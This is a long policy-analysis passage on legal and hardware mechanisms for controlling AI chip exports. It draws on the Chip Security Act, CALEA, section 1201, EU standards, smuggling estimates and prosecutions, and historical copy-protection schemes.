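Sharing a signing key would limit who can change the rules in a chip, but legislatures increasingly decide whether the chip has such rules. A statute can require companies to build a mechanism, or punish people who bypass one that a company built by choice. It can also rely on a standards body for technical details. A court can strike down an agency's order to build a mechanism if the legislature gave the agency no power over the device.

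### The Chip Security Act

U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025 to make it harder to smuggle American AI chips. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on every advanced AI chip before export.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the tracking requirements as "potentially infeasible". A cosponsor said NVIDIA privately disagreed, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Also in March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the requirements 42–0. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

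The later versions no longer insist on a location check. They require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. In the June amendment, this can be any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another body that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable
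- ping-based location verification, using secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can demonstrate this "with significant confidence"

An attestation here is a company's assurance, not a signed report from a device. The company must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company could certify this for its own data centres abroad, but a manufacturer that sells its chips outright could not.

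Only the third option is necessarily a built-in rule. Audits and company assurances are ordinary legal enforcement, in which people check other people. The Secretary can also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so Commerce might demand pings from a little-known neocloud but accept a written assurance from Microsoft.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that owners can prepare for periodic audits by moving incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The objection seems right, especially given the alleged use of replica servers to fool inspectors. But the Act's wording doesn't rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations.

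### What changed between versions

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Location verification | A mechanism for detecting diversion, which may be an audit |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Changing how smuggled chips work | Commerce must study methods | No such study required |
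| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Allowed, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

Most of these changes gave Commerce and the industry more flexibility. The committee's March version required a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment required one only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, which must consider cost and American technological leadership. The Secretary could also waive the requirements after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that other export-control powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips.

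The 2025 bill obliged a licence holder to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. A chip that stopped responding might not have counted. The June amendment weakens the duty by letting Commerce decide whether to require reports, but it also broadens what can trigger one. Commerce could require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs, so a chip that stopped responding would be enough.

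Both versions also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which could serve as the central registry that pings need. Violations would fall under export-control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison for wilful offences.

The June amendment does not direct Commerce to apply any of this to chips inside the United States. A smuggler could therefore buy chips from an American data centre and ship them abroad without running the tracking software. NVIDIA might install the same firmware everywhere, but the amendment would not require domestic buyers to use it.

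Its clause on kill switches is weaker than it may appear, because it does not forbid them. It provides only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) Another clause preserves the Secretary's other export-control powers, and a manufacturer could still add a switch itself. The clause would therefore do little to reassure a Chinese buyer who already distrusts NVIDIA's firmware.

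The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and the first rule may use only techniques feasible when the law is enacted. If the president signed a law with these terms on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by mid-July 2027, propose regulations by mid-September and finish them by 20 December 2027. It would have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and then up to two more years to require them. Rehman thinks such periods are far too long given the pace of AI, but notes that Commerce can act sooner.

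### The defence bill of December 2026

By mid-July, lawmakers were moving to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the defence bill, Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). On 8 December, leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees released a negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

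The negotiated bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) traces some of the bill's language to the Chip Security Act. The South Korean newspaper 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) adds that exported data-centre AI chips would need a security mechanism to check for diversion. It is unclear from these accounts whether the audit option, the waiver and the kill-switch clause survived the negotiations.

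As of 9 December, the bill was not yet law. The House could vote on it that week, but the Senate also had to pass it and the president had to sign it. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so the chip provisions have a better chance of passing as part of one than they had alone.

The same bill would make Commerce require licences for companies in China and other countries of concern to use large amounts of advanced computing power remotely. That would give a firmer legal basis to the remote-access controls that BIS introduced in November. A chip's owner could then have separate legal duties covering where the chip is and who uses it.

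### Interception by design

The United States has required companies to build in access before. In the early 1990s, the FBI worried that digital exchanges and mobile phones would make wiretaps impossible. Congress responded with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to officials who have a court order or other lawful authority. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications, extended the duty to broadband providers and many internet telephone services.

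Like the later versions of the Chip Security Act, CALEA specifies a result and leaves much of the design to industry. Law enforcement agencies may not dictate the design of a carrier's equipment. A carrier need not be able to decrypt a message unless it supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. A carrier employee must also take part in activating any interception at the carrier's premises, so officials cannot switch on a tap from their own office without the carrier's involvement.

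That last safeguard depends on the equipment working as the law assumes. *The Athens Affair* (Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, 2007) describes how intruders used interception functions inside Vodafone Greece's network. A software update in 2003 had installed these functions in switches made by Ericsson. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that operators normally used to set up and log taps.

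The intruders added their own software to the switches in 2004. It used the interception functions directly, copied the calls of about 100 people, including Greece's prime minister, to 14 prepaid mobile phones, and hid its activity from Vodafone's staff. Ericsson found the software in March 2005, after an update by the intruders had disrupted some text messages.

The Greek affair shows how a legal requirement can spread beyond the country that adopts it, although CALEA did not cause the affair. Manufacturers sell similar switches in many countries, so they find it convenient to include interception functions that some of those countries require. A customer can then receive the functions without the controls meant to accompany them.

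In the Salt Typhoon intrusions, which became public in 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the networks of several large American carriers. The FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA reported that the hackers stole customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The information requested under court orders could be especially useful to a foreign intelligence service because it might show which of its agents the FBI was watching.

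In an August 2025 advisory, American and allied agencies traced the hackers' entry mainly to publicly known flaws in network equipment, so CALEA is not solely to blame for the breach. The hackers could have stolen call records even from a network with no lawful wiretaps. But the interception systems gave them another valuable target once they were inside. In December 2024, American officials advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which neither a carrier nor someone who breaks into its network can read.

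The FCC responded in January 2025 by interpreting CALEA as requiring carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. In November, under new leadership, it withdrew that interpretation, calling it legally mistaken and ineffective, and pointed to carriers' voluntary improvements. CALEA still requires carriers to be able to intercept communications, but how far the law requires them to defend the rest of their networks is less clear.

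These cases are stronger evidence against kill switches than against location checks. An attacker who took over a remote kill switch could stop other people's work, much as the Greek intruders could listen to other people's calls. Taking over a landmark server would let an attacker falsify a chip's location, but not read its data or turn it off. Commerce's record of chip locations and users would still be a useful target, since it could help a foreign government find sensitive data centres. A law that requires such a record should therefore also require its protection. The June amendment calls for Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it assesses stronger mechanisms, but its safeguards for the record itself are less specific.

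### A law against picking the lock

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute protects digital locks that companies already have reason to build, whereas a mandate requires mechanisms they might not have built otherwise. Congress added the section in 1998 because film studios, record companies and software publishers feared that digital locks would be useless if anyone could legally break them.

Section 1201 has two main prohibitions. The first forbids bypassing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The second forbids making or selling tools mainly intended for bypassing either access controls or measures that protect a copyright owner's other rights, such as copying. A person can violate section 1201 without infringing copyright, for example by breaking the access control on a lawfully purchased film just to watch it.

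The statute can protect a digital lock even after it has largely failed as a technical barrier. DVDs used an encryption system called CSS, which programmers broke in 1999. When film studios sued a website that distributed the program for breaking it, its operators argued that such a weak system did not "effectively" control access. A federal court rejected the argument in 2000 because CSS controlled access in its ordinary operation.

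Section 1201 can help a company enforce rules that have little to do with copying. The printer maker Lexmark used it to sue a firm whose chips let other companies' toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers. In 2004, an appeals court sided with the chip firm, partly because anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could already read the program that Lexmark claimed to be protecting. Another appeals court reached a similar result in a dispute over garage-door openers. These decisions limit companies' ability to use section 1201 to block compatible products, but the law still protects many locks on software.

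Congress anticipated that locks would sometimes prevent lawful uses. It wrote permanent exceptions for activities such as some security testing and making programs work together. It also created a procedure for temporary exemptions:

1. Every three years, people ask the US Copyright Office to exempt particular uses of particular classes of work.
2. Supporters must show that the ban on bypassing access controls harms, or is likely to harm, lawful uses. Opponents can reply.
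3. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, consults a Commerce Department agency and makes a recommendation.
4. The Librarian of Congress adopts the exemptions, which last until the next round.

The Copyright Office now makes it easier to renew an exemption that nobody meaningfully opposes, but renewal is not automatic. In 2012, the Librarian of Congress declined to continue an exemption for unlocking newly bought mobile phones for use with another carrier. More than 100,000 people signed a petition in protest, and Congress restored the exemption by statute in 2014.

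Even when a request succeeds, the exemption covers only bypassing a lock, not selling tools to do it. In 2024, the Librarian allowed owners to bypass locks on commercial food-preparation equipment for repair, which helped restaurants with broken ice-cream machines. But a company that sold those restaurants an unlocking device could still face a lawsuit, and the exemption is much less useful to a restaurant that has to write its own unlocking software.

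AI researchers had less success in that round when they sought an exemption to test generative AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Register recommended against it because the main obstacle appeared to be companies' control of their own services, including their power to suspend researchers' accounts, rather than section 1201. That reasoning was plausible, but researchers still had no protection from the suspensions that worried them.

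For AI chips, section 1201 might reinforce a signature check that protects copyrighted firmware. Someone who defeated the check in the United States to run altered firmware could face a claim from the manufacturer as well as an export-control investigation. The claim would be uncertain, because a court would have to decide whether the check controlled access to the firmware or only prevented the chip from running a replacement. Section 1201 would also offer little help against chips smuggled abroad. Many countries have similar laws, but a Chinese court is unlikely to use one to help the United States enforce its export controls.

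### Standards inside the EU's AI Act

Legislators often rely on standards because a statute containing every technical detail would be unmanageable. CALEA, for example, treats a carrier as compliant if it follows an appropriate public industry standard. When an industry group published the first such standard in 1997, the FBI considered it too narrow and privacy groups considered it too broad. A regulator and a court could still revise or reject what the industry wrote. The FCC added several capabilities in 1999, and an appeals court sent some of them back to the agency the following year.

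The EU uses *harmonised standards* more systematically. Under its AI Act, providers of high-risk AI, such as software for screening job applicants, must among other duties make their systems automatically record events while operating. For most systems, however, the Act does not specify exactly which events to log or in what format. A standard can turn the general duty into requirements that an engineer can build and test.

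The Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Experts from companies, universities and public-interest groups negotiate drafts through national delegations. If the Commission accepts a finished standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it then receives a *presumption of compliance* with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

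The presumption mainly changes who has to explain what. Suppose a company sells a recruitment system whose logging follows the cited standard. A regulator can still investigate and show that the system violates the Act, but it has to overcome the presumption. If the company uses its own logging method, it must explain why that method satisfies the Act's broad wording. The choice matters more for some biometric systems, because a provider can assess its own system only if it fully applies the relevant standards. Otherwise, it must use an independent assessor.

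Standards of this kind are formally voluntary, and companies usually have to buy the text, but many will follow them because the alternative is more expensive and less certain. A standard does not enforce itself. It can specify a log or a stop control, but the developer has to build these into the system, and somebody has to use them.

The system depends on the standards being ready in time. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline set in the Commission's original request. The subject was difficult, and the experts had to turn legal aims such as protecting fundamental rights into tests for very different products. In October 2025, the two bodies adopted emergency measures to speed up the work. Small groups could finish delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public consultation could skip the usual final vote before publication. These measures saved time by removing some of the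 opportunities for agreement that help to justify relying on standards bodies.

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final date after which they would apply anyway. Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates, which the revised timetable uses.

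| High-risk systems | Original start | Revised start |
|---|---|---|
| Used in listed areas, such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates are the better choice. Under the Commission's proposal, companies could have postponed their legal duties until the final date by slowing the committees in which their own employees were writing the standards. This could have happened even unintentionally, because any expert can find one more objection. With fixed dates, delaying the standards no longer postpones the duties, although providers may again have to comply before a suitable standard exists. If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can write *common specifications* itself, but it would need to find much of the same expertise.

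### The broadcast flag

American television shows why an agency cannot always turn a technical request into a mandate. Studios feared that viewers would share copies of digital broadcasts online. In 2003, the FCC approved the *broadcast flag*, a small piece of data that a broadcaster could add to its signal. A compliant receiver would detect the flag and stop the viewer from freely redistributing the programme.

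The signal remained unencrypted, so a receiver built to ignore the broadcast flag could still show and record the programme, just as a crawler can ignore robots.txt and still receive a page. The flag would have worked only if manufacturers had to obey it, so the FCC required every device made from 1 July 2005 that could receive digital television to obey the flag. It also began to approve methods for recording and transmitting flagged programmes.

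The American Library Association and other groups challenged the rule. Libraries wanted to use broadcast clips in teaching, for example, but a receiver could not distinguish a lawful extract from an unlawful copy. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in *American Library Association v. FCC* in May 2005, less than two months before it was due to take effect.

The judges decided that the FCC had no authority to impose the flag, without deciding whether it was good policy or interfered too much with lawful copying. Congress had given the FCC power over communication by wire and radio, including the equipment used to send and receive it, but the flag restricted what a device did with a programme after the broadcast was complete. The FCC argued that its general powers covered this, but the court disagreed.

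Congress could have changed the result by passing a new statute. In an earlier statute, it had required manufacturers to equip most new televisions with the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by rating. But bills to authorise the broadcast flag failed, and the FCC formally deleted the rule in 2011.

A similar challenge to location checks would be much weaker if Congress passed the Chip Security Act, because the act would expressly require Commerce to mandate a mechanism for them. A kill-switch requirement would be easier to challenge, because Commerce would have to find the authority elsewhere in export-control law, and opponents could argue that Congress had considered such switches and chosen not to require them.

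They might struggle to get that argument heard. The June amendment applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court. Judges may still hear claims that an agency has plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those are harder to win. The libraries stopped the broadcast flag through ordinary judicial review, much of which would be unavailable to a chipmaker or data-centre owner.

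## Does a built-in rule bind more tightly than a law?

Supporters of adding location checks to AI chips argue that export law alone has not stopped smuggling. The record since 2024 allows a rough test of that claim, because researchers have estimated how many restricted chips reached China and prosecutors have described in some detail how smugglers got them there.

### Counting chips that nobody declared

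CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) later put the median at 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. Many of the later chips were faster than an H100, so Epoch AI also estimated the total computing power, equivalent to about 660,000 H100s. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

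Epoch AI reached this total in two ways. The first began with indictments and news reports of diverted or missing chips, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. The researchers reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s really arrived in the known cases, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at a rate of 10%.

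The second method started from the sellers in China, where trading in these chips is legal and journalists can ask about it. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each one handled. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would account for 120,000 chips. They then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100s. This agreement is encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent because they share some of the same cases. Epoch AI's 90% range for the combined estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

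Even the high end of that range is consistent with the law having some effect. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Chinese buyers would hardly pay that if they could order openly, so the ban at least makes the chips much more expensive, though it clearly does not keep them out.

### The prosecutions and the agency behind them

Prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes:

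- **Super Micro.** In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three directed a Southeast Asian firm to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The contractor pleaded guilty in October, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. The co-founder denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.
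- **Hao Global.** This Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI counts 1,776 of the chips as having reached China.
- **Janford Realtor.** Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes a Florida company with an estate agent's name that exported 400 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s.
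- **The Taiwan case.** In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an NVIDIA manager, over 130 servers containing restricted chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

The Super Micro case shows how late ordinary checks can come. The company audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China. The auditors allegedly inspected replicas of the kind already described. Before a later government inspection, a surveillance camera filmed the contractor and a broker using a hair dryer to move the labels.

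BIS is small for its job. Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal 2024 to cover all controlled exports, not just chips. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports that the agency asked Congress for $450 million, up from $235 million the year before, and for 290 more enforcement agents. It had 25 export control officers abroad and wanted more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. CNAS calculated that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made about $140 million, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was $55 million.

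More agents would help, but they would still have many smuggling routes to watch. Harithas, in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, identifies 11 tactics that smugglers can combine. Feldgoise told Tavenner that enforcement could not prevent all smuggling, and that the aim is to find and disrupt the large rings.

### When detection is enough

The law deters a smuggler who cares only about money if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain.

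In a hypothetical case, a smuggler gains $10,000 on each chip and would pay a $100,000 penalty for each one that investigators detect. Smuggling loses money on average only if the chance of detection exceeds 10%. At 5%, the expected penalty is $5,000, which leaves an expected profit of $5,000 per chip. If a location check raises the chance to 30%, the expected penalty is $30,000 and the smuggler can expect to lose $20,000 per chip. The check would deter the smuggler even though the chip would still work normally in China.

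A government could also raise the penalty. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000 a chip to deter smuggling, and a shell company with no assets cannot pay a penalty of any size. Export-control law allows prison sentences of up to 20 years, but judges sometimes impose much shorter ones. In June 2026, a court in California sentenced a man to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

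The invented gain is close to a real one. One broker in Epoch AI's database handled 4,800 chips that would have cost about $180 million from the manufacturer and sold for $230 million, a difference of roughly $10,400 per chip before expenses. The real chance of punishment is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's 25% is the share of smuggling that anyone, including journalists, detects, and some of the people involved are never tried. If prosecutors could reach only a fifth of the smugglers that a location check exposed, 30% detection would mean a 6% chance of punishment, and smuggling in the example would be profitable again. A location check therefore needs a penalty that works abroad, such as cutting off a buyer's supply of new chips.

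Repeated smuggling is riskier than the figures for one chip suggest. If each shipment has a 5% chance of detection, a ring that sends 20 has a 64% chance of having at least one detected (1 − 0.95²⁰), and its records may then reveal the rest. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), so smugglers who don't know which shipments are tracked have to worry about all of them.

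### Law and built-in rules compared

| | Law | Built-in rule |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Punishes afterwards, and deters people who expect punishment | Acts before or during the forbidden act |
| Reach across borders | Needs the help of local police and courts | Goes wherever the device goes |
| Exceptions | A judge or official can make one after hearing the facts | The designer must foresee it, or leave someone able to override the rule |
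| Errors | Usually slow enough to dispute first | Immediate, and repeated on every similar device |
| Cost per case | High, because people must investigate | Close to zero once the system exists |
| Speed of change | Months or years | Days for firmware, years for hardware |
| Manner of failure | Usually one offender at a time | Possibly every device at once |

The clearest advantage of a built-in rule over a law is its reach. American law cannot punish a seller in Shenzhen who breaks no Chinese law, and one of the three Super Micro defendants was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. A chip that needs a signed permit would stop working without one in Shenzhen just as it would in Texas. This advantage applies only to rules that act on the chip itself. If a rule only produces a report that a chip is missing, officials in Washington still have to find someone to arrest.

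Checking chips through a network of landmarks would also cost far less than sending officers to data centres. Avellar and Grunewald's higher estimate for running one was $12.5 million a year, or about 3 cents a check if the network checked a million chips every day.

However, if 0.1% of those million daily checks wrongly failed, a rule that stopped any chip after one failure would shut down 1,000 legitimate chips a day. A rule that only sent a report would keep those chips running, but 25 officers abroad could not investigate 1,000 reports a day. The system would have to repeat failed checks and report only the chips that kept failing, which would also give a real smuggler more time.

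A built-in rule can allow exceptions, as law does, by letting an official override it. For instance, a chip whose permit has expired during an earthquake might accept an emergency permit. This restores some judgment, but also some of the cost and delay that the built-in rule was supposed to remove. It also creates a risk that officials will grant exceptions corruptly.

How quickly a mistake can be corrected depends on whether it is in the law, the firmware or the circuits. When the United States first restricted AI chips in October 2022, it limited, among other things, how fast they could exchange data. NVIDIA permanently blew fuses on A100s to bring them below that limit, and sold the result to China as the A800. Gregory Allen testified to a House of Representatives committee that officials had privately realised by December 2022 that such chips would defeat the policy, but the government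 did not change its rule until October 2023. China bought an enormous number in the meantime. The fuses worked as NVIDIA intended, but the legal threshold was wrong, and correcting it took a year for new sales and was impossible for the chips already in China. A mistake in firmware could have been corrected sooner, provided that owners installed the update, but a flaw in the circuits can last as long as the chip.

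### Grimmelmann on rigid rules and sudden failure

Grimmelmann's *Regulation by Software* (2005) traces several of these differences to a common cause. Lessig had treated code as a kind of architecture. Grimmelmann replied that software differs from walls and speed bumps because it makes decisions automatically, applies them at once, and can carry out almost any rule a programmer can write down. It therefore handles rigid rules better than flexible ones. A program can enforce "no more than three copies", but it cannot tell whether a fourth copy is for a lawful parody. Software's workings can also be hidden from its users, who cannot simply ignore it, and it can fail suddenly when someone finds a bug.

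Grimmelmann found that software was well suited to regulating online marketplaces, where traders want clear rules and quick decisions. He found it poorly suited to copy protection, because copyright law has many exceptions that depend on judgment and because opponents have strong reasons to look for flaws in the software.

Export checks fall between these two. Whether a chip is in a forbidden country is a clear question with few valid excuses, so a rigid rule does little harm. Deciding whether a customer is training a dangerous model is much more like deciding whether a copy is fair. People will look for flaws in both checks, and those opposing an export ban may include a government. Grimmelmann's test therefore favours a narrow rule about location over a broad one about purpose, but gives no reason to expect either to last.

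One reply is that software has become less rigid since 2005. A language model could read an owner's explanation and decide whether to make an exception, which a program of that period could not. This might reduce bad refusals, but smugglers could try to deceive the model, and it might give different answers to two owners with the same explanation.

### Zittrain and perfect enforcement

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain had the opposite worry, that built-in rules would work too well. In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), he described how products that stay connected to their makers allow "perfect enforcement". In 2006, for example, a Texas jury found that the satellite company EchoStar had infringed TiVo's patent on digital video recorders. The judge ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the infringing boxes, including those already in customers'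 homes. EchoStar could do this remotely. Otherwise, officers would have had to go into millions of homes to disable the boxes by hand, and a judge would have been very unlikely to order that. An appeals court put the order against EchoStar on hold.

One worry is that built-in rules make bad laws easier to enforce. Enforcing a law through police officers, witnesses and juries takes a good deal of public cooperation, so a law that most people hate tends to go unenforced. If one message can change every device, the government needs only the manufacturer's cooperation. A mistaken or hasty order can also affect everyone before anyone can object.

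But loose enforcement is not always merciful. Police officers who can choose which drivers to stop may choose by race, while a speed camera treats every car alike. Legislators may also repeal a bad law sooner if it is strictly enforced against their friends. And the people who profit from weak enforcement are often businessmen rather than dissenters, like those in the Super Micro case who allegedly had a warehouse full of fake servers.

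The speed camera is only a partial answer, though, because it sends a ticket, which a driver can refuse to pay and contest in court, and it leaves the car running. Zittrain's worry applies most to rules that stop the machine. It matters less for AI chips than for phones, since few households own an H100, but a government could later take a permit system built to keep chips from a foreign army and use it to silence a domestic company. That is a reason to prefer chips that report over chips that stop working, wherever reporting is enough.

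### Clipper, DVDs and HDMI

Zittrain's worry also assumes that built-in rules work. Three well-known ones had powerful sponsors, and opponents published a way around each of them.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a split-key device for scrambling telephone calls. It wanted to give the public strong encryption while still letting police listen to criminals' calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, described a flaw that let users keep the encryption but left officials with nothing they could use to decrypt the calls.

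The flaw was probably not the only reason Clipper failed. Nobody had to use the chip, and free encryption software without stored keys was already spreading. The government bought many of the devices itself and had largely given up on the plan by 1996. When the National Security Agency published the chip's secret cipher in 1998, cryptographers found no practical way to break it faster than trying every key. Because people could choose other products, Clipper is better evidence of how they avoid a built-in rule than of how they bypass one.

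DVD copy protection avoided this problem, at least at first, because a company needed a licence to make a player that could show the studios' films, and the licence forbade manufacturers from making copying easy. Programmers broke CSS, the discs' encryption, about three years after the first players went on sale in late 1996. The industry could not replace CSS without making new discs unplayable on millions of existing machines.

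The licence still restricted companies after the encryption was broken. In 2009, an American court cited both the licence and section 1201 when it stopped the software company RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs to a computer. By then, anyone willing to download unofficial software could copy a disc, but a company that could be identified and sued still could not sell a product that did so. DVD sales in the United States kept growing for several years after the break, so the studios had perhaps needed less protection than they thought.

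Intel developed a system called HDCP that encrypts video travelling over an HDMI cable from a player to a television, so that nobody can record a perfect copy on the way. In the first version, which Intel published in 2000, players could refuse any device whose keys had leaked. In September 2010, somebody published the master key for the whole system, and refusing individual devices no longer helped. Intel confirmed that the key was genuine and warned that it could sue anyone who used it in a product. The leak did not expose later versions, which have a different design and are generally required for 4K video.

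| | Meant to prevent | Time before a published break | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Calls that police could not unscramble | About 1 year | The cipher |
| CSS on DVDs | Copying, and playback on unlicensed machines | About 3 years | Licences, backed by courts |
| HDCP, first version | Recording video between player and screen | About 10 years | Licences, and a redesigned successor |

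The cases suggest that a way around a built-in rule matters least when the rule mainly targets companies, which are also bound by law or licences. No law or licence backed NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, and miners used software to remove it as soon as they could.

### What one break can do

Publishing a way around a chip's firmware check may defeat that check on every chip of the same model, a problem security engineers call "break once, run everywhere". By contrast, an export ban still applies to everyone else after a smuggler gets away with 400 chips.

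A built-in rule that starts out stricter than a law can become less effective if nobody repairs it. Suppose a law deters 60% of would-be offenders every year. A built-in rule stops 99% of them while it is intact and none after a published break, and it has a 20% chance of such a break each year. The share of offenders it can be expected to stop falls to 79% after one year (0.8 × 0.99), 63% after two and 51% after three, which is worse than the law. Making the intact rule stop 99.9% instead of 99% would hardly change these results. But if engineers fixed each break within six months, the rule would be out of action only about a tenth of the time and would stay well ahead of the law.

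Some breaks spread more easily than others. Anyone could copy the small program that broke DVD copy protection, whereas a laboratory that opens an AI chip gets only that chip's key. But a flaw in the firmware that all the chips share would let a break spread as easily as the DVD program did.

Laws can also fail for everybody at once. Any chipmaker could have used the gap that led to the A800, and a court can strike down a regulation with a single ruling, as happened to the broadcast flag. But a legal failure usually happens in public, so the government knows about it and can respond, whereas a team that breaks a chip's security for a foreign state has no reason to publish its method.

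Laws and built-in rules are therefore best used together. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented", and little in the record contradicts this. A company that ran altered firmware on 50,000 chips would still need technicians, electricity and a supplier of spare parts, and any of these could expose the company. The law gives technicians a reason to talk to investigators, who can use a built-in rule to identify which company to ask about. Neither works this way when a state is protecting the company.

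### Seals that show or seals that hold

Since mechanisms break, their designers must decide whether to aim for chips that nobody can tamper with or chips that reveal tampering. The early memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) gives the best argument for tamper-proof chips. Punishing a violation afterwards may be pointless if it has caused a catastrophe, and no state will hold back unless it is confident that its rivals cannot cheat. Ansari argues for chips that reveal tampering, on the model of nuclear inspection.

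Tamper-evident chips can be useful even if their seals are fairly unreliable. Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips and altered 1,000 of them. An inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the seals reveal tampering only half the time, the inspector must examine 600 for the same chance of detecting it. If the state altered 10,000 chips, which would be more useful to it, examining 30 would be enough with perfect seals and about 60 with the unreliable ones. By contrast, a tamper-proof design that failed half the time would be almost worthless, because the state could use the chips on which the attack had worked.

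The calculation assumes that the altered chips are among those the inspector can choose from. A state could keep them in an undeclared building, where the seals would not help detect them, so inspectors would again need a registry of all the chips.

Inspectors would also need to arrive in time. The 10²⁶ FLOP training run in the earlier cloud example took 96 days. With inspections every six months, a developer could alter its chips, complete the run and destroy the evidence between two visits. With monthly inspections, an inspector would normally arrive before the run was a third complete. The right interval depends on how long the forbidden act takes, so it will shrink as chips and algorithms improve.

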